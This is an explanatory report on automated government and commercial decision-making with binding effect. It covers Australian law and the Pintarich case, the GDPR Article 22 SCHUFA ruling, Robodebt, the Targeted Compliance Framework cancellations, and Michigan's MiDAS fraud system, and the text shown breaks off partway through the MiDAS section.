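# When algorithms decide: cases in which software held binding authority over people, money and markets

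## What makes an algorithm's decision binding

Automated decision-making is an institution's use of software to do some or all of the work of deciding something about a person, a payment or a trade. It is older than modern artificial intelligence. The examples in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* range from programs that calculate a benefit rate using a formula in legislation to machine-learning tools that make predictions. Much of this software only gives a result that a person considers before deciding. In other systems, the result takes effect without a person deciding that particular case. A debt appears on someone's account, a benefit stops, an exchange halts trading or money leaves a fund.

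### Binding, advisory, and binding in practice

An output is *binding* if it takes effect without a person having to adopt it, or if the responsible person may not change it. Scotland's Winter Heating Payment is a routine example. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* describes a process in which a computer checks the criteria and makes the award to anyone who meets them. Caseworkers deal only with manual applications. Only the computer's awards are binding, since a person who gets no automatic award can still apply manually.

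An output is *advisory* if a person is free to accept, change or ignore it before anything happens. For example, a program's preliminary assessment of a licence application is advisory if an official reads it and then decides whether to grant the licence.

Some outputs are advisory on paper but *binding in practice* because targets, workload or habit lead staff to follow them almost always. A loan officer, for example, may be free to lend to an applicant with a poor credit score but rarely do so. Staff manuals will not reveal this, but a count of how often staff depart from the output might. A low count is ambiguous, though, because staff may be deferring to the tool or may find that it is usually right.

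### Four sources of binding force

Software's output is binding only when a law, regulation, contract or software deployment makes it so. This is the *grant of authority*.

An algorithm's decision is most explicitly binding when a statute treats it as an official's decision. Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* does this. In the Federal Register of Legislation's 2019 compilation, its first subsection lets the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to operate under the Secretary's control "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions". The second subsection makes any decision by such a program legally the Secretary's own, so the Secretary answers for it, but the section does not require the Secretary or anyone else to have looked at it. The section covers decisions that call for judgement as well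 as those that need only arithmetic. The Register lists the Act as still in force, with a latest compilation of 19 September 2026, and the staff manual of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, cites section 6A under the same title.

Australian drafters have since become warier. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for the officials who commission new laws, requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes administrative decisions. It also requires the law to name, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible, usually a minister or agency head. Officials must take legal advice before they automate a decision that involves discretion or evaluation, such as whether a person has made "reasonable efforts". Parliamentary committees check whether a program would apply fixed criteria where the law calls for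 a judgement on the individual case.

Older grants vary widely. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. No general framework governs them. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would create a mandatory framework to prevent a repeat of Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme.

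A regulation can also prescribe the formula. If the law fixes how to compute a benefit rate, the official who applies it has no discretion, and it makes little legal difference whether a clerk or a program does the calculation. A person can still complain about errors caused by faulty code or bad data. Someone treated badly by a correctly applied formula is in a harder position, because they can only challenge the formula itself.

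Contracts and exchange rulebooks are binding because the parties agreed to them in advance. A trading firm that joins an exchange accepts its rules, including those the exchange's computers apply without human approval. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justice Kerr cited automated share trading, in which "[m]achines make contracts with machines", as evidence that automation had spread well beyond government.

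Finally, code can carry out a decision automatically. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds assets and transfers them when its coded conditions are met, without an official having to recognise the result. The decision is therefore binding in practice before any court rules on it. A person who loses money may still have a good legal claim, but by then someone else has the asset.

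### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

Clauses like section 6A are needed because courts might not otherwise treat whatever an agency's computer sends out as the agency's decision, as *Pintarich* shows.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office put his debt at $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 of general interest charge, the interest that builds up on unpaid tax. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke to both men and meant to collect the tax first and consider the interest later. He then keyed some information into what he called a "template bulk issue letter", and the system generated and sent a letter dated 8 December. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" inclusive of estimated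 interest. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The office kept considering his request for remission. In May 2015 it refused most of the request and demanded a further $344,604.90. Later it told him that the December letter had "issued in error", and in May 2016 it granted a partial remission. Pintarich went to court. He argued that the office had already used its power to remit in December 2014 and could not use it again.

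Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but they still ruled against him. Drawing on an earlier refugee case, *Semunigus*, they held that a decision to remit requires somebody to think the matter through to a conclusion and then express it in some outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached a conclusion only about the payment plan, not about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum. The majority accepted that people might see the outcome as unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

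Justice Kerr dissented. *Semunigus* concerned a tribunal that had plainly reached a conclusion, and the dispute was over when its decision became final. Kerr thought the case's description of how decisions usually come about, written to settle that question, was a poor test for a letter produced from a template. Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Had Celantano dictated a letter, received a faulty typescript and signed it unread, the office would have been bound by it. A court order is likewise a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended. If agencies could disown their letters by giving evidence about an officer's private thoughts, nobody could safely rely on one. Kerr also doubted that such cases would be rare. The expectation that a human mind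 stands behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and Kerr thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt.

The case was narrower than the general problem, because a human officer started the process and the judges had no clause like section 6A to apply. But if a court applied the majority's test literally to a fully automated system without such a clause, the output would not be a decision at all, which is a strong practical reason to legislate. On reliance, the dissent seems the better guide, because people borrow money and pay debts relying on official letters. The majority's rule also helps agencies more than it helps the people who deal with them. It let the tax office escape an output that favoured the taxpayer, but a person who receives an unfavourable output will usually obey it. Kerr noted that many merely purported decisions keep their practical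 effect until someone persuades a court to set them aside.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

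The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to leave a loophole when one company produces a score by machine and passes it to another, where a human takes the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

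SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

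The court held that the score was itself the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. The court relied on the finding of the referring court in Wiesbaden that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the score worked. So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, whether or not the person affected invokes the prohibition. The court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied an exception for SCHUFA.

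In effect, the court treated an output that was binding in practice as binding outright. But it set no threshold for "strongly", so later cases have depended largely on proof. In Germany, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) eased the burden on claimants. If a firm pays for scores, the regional court presumes that the score decisively influenced the firm's decision unless the other side shows otherwise.

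Austria's highest administrative court has been stricter about a different element, the existence of a decision. In a case the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided in June, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The lower court thought it enough that a poor score could trigger an automatic refusal to let him pay by invoice or instalments. The higher court annulled that judgment, holding that the score must have shaped an actual decision about the person. The two positions are compatible, since a court can presume that a score influenced a decision and still require evidence that somebody made one.

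A longer Austrian dispute concerned whether human advisers or the software made the decision. The public employment service had built a tool to estimate jobseekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority argued before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) that advisers had the last word only under internal guidelines, which did not bind the service and which outsiders could not check. That court sent the case back for a fresh review. In September 2025 the lower court found for the employment service because advisers kept full authority and could override the tool, as Eurofound recorded in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). That formal power is little evidence of how often busy advisers would have overridden the tool. By the time of the ruling, the service had already had to delete the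 data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

Other rulings concern what scoring companies must explain. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that people have no right to see the algorithm, according to Blasek's (2025) conference slides. PPC Land reported in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* that in November 2025 the Wiesbaden court nevertheless required an individual explanation of the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, which had preceded a refused loan.

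The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, included a plan to weaken Article 22. The campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the member states' first compromise text had dropped the plan.

### Override, appeal, reversal and changing the rule

Suppose a program wrongly cuts a woman's pension. If an official notices and restores the correct amount before the cut takes effect, that is an *override*. If nobody notices in time, she can bring an *appeal* after the cut. Paying her back is a *reversal*, which the agency can make for her alone or for everyone affected by the same mistake. Correcting the code or the formula is a *change of rule*, which protects future pensioners but doesn't repay those who have already lost money. A successful appeal can repay the woman while leaving the faulty rule in place.

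These powers can conflict. When an official replaces the program's decision with a new one, it may be unclear whether the person can appeal against the new decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials to settle this in advance. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's 2023 compilation of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, a person could apply for internal review and then go to a tribunal, which Australia has since replaced. The Secretary could keep paying the person during the review, but had no general duty to do so. For someone with no savings, whether payments continue may matter more than the eventual ruling.

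Three questions therefore apply to any binding output. The first is who granted its authority, by which legal or technical route, and whether the grant covered what the software did. The second is how people contested errors, which depends on whether they could find out the reasons, who had to prove what, and whether the output stayed in force during the challenge. The third is how the errors were reversed, how long that took, and whether the remedy reached only those who complained. Reversal on a large scale also needs a *fallback*, a procedure for deciding cases when the algorithm is switched off. Without one, an agency may have to choose between running a system it knows to be faulty and leaving people with no decision.

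## Robodebt and automated payment cancellations in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Software compared tax records with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the government service that pays benefits, and raised a debt when a person could not explain a difference. The method had no legal basis, and Justice Murphy (2021) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

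Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran Centrelink and devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services handled benefits law and policy.

### From tax record to debt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records may show a year's wages as one sum because employers can report them that way. Human Services had long compared the two, but before 2015 a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year, officers picked the 20,000 or so files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, made the employer supply detailed pay records. This account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that Catherine Holmes led in 2022 and 2023. The Tasmanian Times published the commission's overview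 in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

Under Robodebt, when the tax office's figure for a person's income differed from the one Human Services held, Human Services sent a letter telling the person about the difference and requiring them to confirm or update their income by a set date, usually online. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the gap, the software divided the tax office's figure equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as though the person had earned the average, and treated any excess already paid as a debt. The software also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed the tax office's figure. Many confirmed it because the annual total was right, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it, often across a whole year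 in which they had worked for only a few months.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work at A$2,000 a fortnight. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have left A$13,000 undeclared while on benefits. Averaging also understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but this does not reduce her debt because she claimed no benefit then. The debt would be smaller than A$13,000, since benefits fall by only part of what a person earns and an overpayment cannot exceed the benefit itself, but she would still be repaying money to which she was fully entitled.

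Averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. As Murphy observed, many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so the method was least accurate for the people the department used it on.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that Human Services could demand pay records from employers but now left people to find their own. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Letters to former recipients often went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact,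 so the department could have foreseen that most cases would end in averaging. According to the Royal Commission, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, or 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

Human Services then collected the debts by deducting instalments from current benefits and using private debt collectors to pursue people who no longer received benefits. It could also seize the tax refunds of these former recipients. It could add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, without evidence that the person had broken any reporting rule. Some people first learned of their debt from a collector. The notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt, which made it very hard to dispute.

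Some errors were ordinary software faults. For example, the system sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But the debts would have been unlawful even without these faults, and staff had applied the same approach by hand in the 2015 pilots. Automation greatly increased its scale. Officers had once reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

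### Authority assumed without legislation

Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* gave a computer no wider powers than the head of the department had, and nobody had the power to find a debt from averaged income alone. The government would have needed new legislation to do that, as its own lawyers had advised.

In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with a law that measured it by the fortnight. A policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Cameron Brown, a former director in the department, told the inquiry that the advice was "black and white" and "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS News reported. Lisa Keeling, a departmental lawyer, said that nobody had passed the advice on to Human Services at the time.

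Human Services learned anyway that Social Services thought the plan would need legislation. By 16 January 2015 Human Services officials had told their minister, Marise Payne, that the law might need to change, according to a timeline in LSJ, a legal journal. On 12 February they reported Social Services' view in a formal briefing to Payne and to Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, who later became prime minister. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

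By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out the warning. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. They did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, less than five weeks after Morrison had signed the briefing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the proposal was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

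The Royal Commission thought that no official closely involved could have believed the plan had stopped using averaging. The proposal still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Holmes also thought that a lawful version would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and that this would have met strong opposition.

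The inquiry found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He knew that the scheme relied on averaging and that his own department had said it needed legislation, but he did not ask why the final proposal contradicted that advice without explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom Holmes had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It cleared Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services, of corrupt conduct. The two findings on Morrison are consistent, because his failure to question the proposal was not in itself corrupt.

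### The defence of averaging

Ministers and officials argued that nothing had really changed. Morrison testified that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected that evidence as untrue, in a passage reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices. Human Services had averaged income before, but only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

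The scheme's defenders had a better argument when they called averaging a last resort. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that the government could rely on averaged income if a person had a chance to provide better information and did not. The lawyer cited no statute or case in support. Failing to reply is not evidence of steady earnings, least of all when the person never received the letter, and the government could have asked the employer. The argument still has some appeal, because without such a rule people who had under-reported their income could avoid repayment by ignoring letters.

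Officials also relied on the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. After many news stories over Christmas 2016 about wrong debts, Human Services paused the online system, and the Ombudsman began an inquiry. Social Services at first gave him only the favourable 2017 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 documents and told him that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct their data, although the plan had included that opportunity from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but accepted that the rules behind the system complied with the law. The system resumed, and for more than two years the government cited his report against its critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in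 serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading him. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

### Rulings that the department did not follow

Anyone with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set the debt aside. Some people appealed despite the uninformative notices, and the tribunal often agreed with them. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to 30 May 2017 in which tribunal members rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

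Human Services corrected those individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging other people's income. If it thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level for an authoritative answer, but it did not. The law required the head of Social Services to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, and Human Services should have referred important ones to that department, but for a long time it did not. Each appeal reversed one debt at most, and because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, the reasoning in one successful appeal was of little use to the next person who appealed.

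In mid-2018 Human Services finally referred a tribunal decision that drew on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent a draft stating that the law did not permit averaging income from tax data. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

Two people then went to the Federal Court, where a ruling would have been much harder to ignore. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with uneven earnings. Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence instead of defending its method and getting a ruling. The new figure was zero, and the department hoped this would end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September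 he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

The government therefore conceded the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The scheme had continued for two and a half years after the last of the 29 tribunal decisions that Murphy counted.

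### Refunds and two settlements

On the day of the announcement, Katherine Prygodicz and others started a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then promised to refund everyone who had paid an averaged debt and to cancel what remained unpaid, without requiring anyone to appeal. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the financial regulator, APRA.

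The refunds did not settle the question of compensation. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, and Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. Each person's share depended on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept the money, so in effect the settlement paid interest. The average share was roughly A$260, for about 394,000 people. Murphy called the scheme "a shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

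The Royal Commission's documents made that view much harder to hold. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains, they argued that it was unfair in light of evidence the original lawyers had not had. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk, that an act was unlawful and would cause harm. The government settled again, without admitting liability.

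On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new settlement. He thought the misfeasance case was especially strong for the period after 2017. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. A company that helped fund the litigation sought A$71.25 million of the compensation, and Beach allowed it A$35 million.

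People who repaid an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach noted many documented cases of such deaths.

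This settlement, unlike the first, pays only people who registered. One objector told the court that the poorest and most vulnerable were the least likely to register, but Beach did not consider the objections a reason to refuse approval. He expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual assessments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Claimants could also lose money if the compensation counted as income, because it could then reduce their benefits. In September 2026 the government announced a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

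The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review, and departments would explain their systems in plain language and open the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts. A public body could audit the systems. The commission also recommended that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that Services Australia generally not collect a debt while the person is disputing it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had since carried out the reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman. The general framework for automation was still only a proposal in 2026.

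### Reconciling the figures

Published figures for the number of people affected range from about 381,000 to more than 600,000, mostly because they count different groups.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in 2010–13 records that officials planned to review | Royal Commission |
| About 648,000 | Members of the class action in 2021 | Murphy |
| About 433,000 | People with unlawful averaged debts | Murphy |
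| About 381,000 | People who paid some or all of such a debt | Murphy |
| About 394,000 | People who shared in the first settlement | Murphy |
| About 202,000 | Class members whose debts did not rest on averaging and who received nothing | Murphy |

The class was larger than the group with unlawful debts because it also included 202,000 people who had answered the letter with payslips or bank statements, and whose debts therefore rested on real earnings. Subtracting them and the 394,000 people who received compensation leaves about 52,000 class members. That is also the difference between the 433,000 people with unlawful debts and the 381,000 who paid, so the 52,000 are evidently the people who owed an averaged debt but never paid any of it. Slightly more people received compensation than had paid, probably because the settlement also covered some averaged debts that the department had later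 recalculated. The government's 2023 figure of "more than 500,000 victims", in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, matches none of these groups.

Beach referred to about 116,000 registered members for the 2026 settlement, while SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gave about 125,000. Beach also accepted late registrations, which may explain the difference.

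The courts put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion, of which the government had collected A$751 million. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion and A$746 million. About A$1 billion of the debts was therefore never paid. SBS News put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the two settlements and the full A$1.763 billion, including the unpaid debts. Schneider's figure of A$1.8 billion for the first settlement also seems to include the cancelled debts. Actual payments, counting both refunds and settlements, come to about A$1.4 billion, and more than half of that is refunds of money people had paid.

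### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Robodebt's software applied a rule that had never been lawful. In a later Australian case, the rule was lawful when the software was built, but the agencies did not update the software when Parliament changed the law.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, sets out what unemployed people must do in return for benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who miss a task without a valid reason collect demerits, and enough demerits put them in a "penalty zone". In this zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, they lose the benefit altogether and must wait four weeks before they can be paid again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides on penalties.

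Under the law until April 2022, the payment "must" be stopped or reduced if an official found no reasonable excuse for the failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. For example, they could spare someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes software that stayed the same after the law began to require a judgement about whether cancelling a payment was appropriate. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The cancellation was therefore a binding output, even though an official's finding triggered it. Under section 6A, the computer's decision could count as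 the department's own, but neither the computer nor the official had made the judgement the law required. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

The agencies had chances to notice the error. The employment department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how far the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked the department about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department assured Services Australia that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Later quality checks did not catch the error because they largely tested whether decisions followed the existing process, which both agencies assumed was lawful.

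Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took nearly six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped them in September, when it knew only of a risk. He thought it knew enough to stop by March, and that by continuing it had left jobseekers to bear the consequences if the advice proved right. The department told his office only in late November.

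Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way. After the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate section of the Act, because the department did not suspend cancellations under that section until 24 September 2024. This brings the total to 1,009, according to Information Age. The cancellations affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but these people lost current income rather than just facing a claim over past payments. The usual benefit was at most A$836.50 a fortnight, below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult at the time, A$978.

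Parliament had foreseen some of the danger, and the same 2022 law required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework with rules on fairness, transparency and freedom from bias in its online services. More than three years later, the framework had still not been issued. The department said it was waiting for the government-wide work on automation that had followed the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the rules and revised them later. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), both agencies accepted his seven recommendations, including one that cancellations under the amended section should not resume until the process complied with the law.

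In April 2020 the department's technical staff found another fault, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole system. Deloitte found it increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that December, examined how the agencies were putting things right for people whose payments they had cancelled. It also covered the private employment services that make many of the earlier decisions about jobseekers, and recommended that DEWR monitor their data for inconsistent decisions. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it on the day of publication, in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

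## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits fraudulently. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, flagged suspicious claims, sent questionnaires, issued fraud findings, calculated penalties and started collecting the money. In most cases, no employee of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the decision. As with Robodebt, people had to disprove a debt that the government had not properly established. Michigan also accused them of lying, which could multiply what they owed by five.

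### From a discrepancy to a seizure

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit against two of the system's contractors. A case typically began when the wages an employer had reported did not fit the benefits a worker had claimed. Staff also opened cases by hand, for instance after a former employer objected that someone had quit rather than been laid off. MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer for people who had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 for those who used paper.

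If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the person had knowingly lied or hidden information to get benefits. Certain answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person indicated that the error was unintentional. The program could not assess intent. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. MiDAS moved her cases from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

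Some of the discrepancies came from income averaging, as in Robodebt. The agency might average wages when an employer had reported only a quarterly total. In Khadija Cole's case, it attributed exactly $733.45 in wages to every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, which suggests averaging. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 for each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that sum, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that the accusation was false.

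State law set the penalty at two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether it reached $500. MiDAS sent the bill with two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the person had lied.

The person then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for the overpayment, the penalty and interest, and had the federal and state tax authorities divert any tax refund to the agency. If this did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages. MiDAS also checked claims from the previous six years, going back as far as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

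### Authority through contracts and configuration

Michigan automated its unemployment system after a financial crisis. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state auditor had also criticised the agency for being too lax. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) put the cost of missed fraud and other errors at $260 million. Another reason to modernise was the age of the existing mainframe, which was 30 years old when the new system, MiDAS, replaced it, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

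The state hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, in about February 2010 to run the project office. In August 2011 it contracted with a software company, FAST Enterprises, to adapt a commercial product. The agency supplied the "logic trees", the branching rules that decided which answers, or missing answers, counted as fraud. The district court traced the system to these contracts and agency choices. It cited no law or published rule that let software find fraud without a person, and nothing like Australia's section 6A. Federal rules required a civil servant to gather the facts and decide eligibility.

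CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and it recommended averaging earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant gave credible figures. But it also advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, and that an examiner should review each one and be able to reject it with a manager's approval. The agency did not follow that advice. It also ignored CSG's suggestion to make clear that answering the questionnaire was not voluntary. Its new form left out the facts behind the accusation, which earlier forms had given.

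When people sued the contractors, the companies called automatic fraud decisions a "myth" and argued that human examiners had handled most of the plaintiffs' cases. The court thought this was irrelevant because staff applied the same logic trees as the software and had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. These examiners had no real power to override the result, so it was binding whether the computer or an employee entered it.

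### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a review the agency finished in late 2016 after pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the rate was based on 22,427 cases, all decided by the computer alone. These were less than half of the 53,633 fraud cases that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counted for the whole period.

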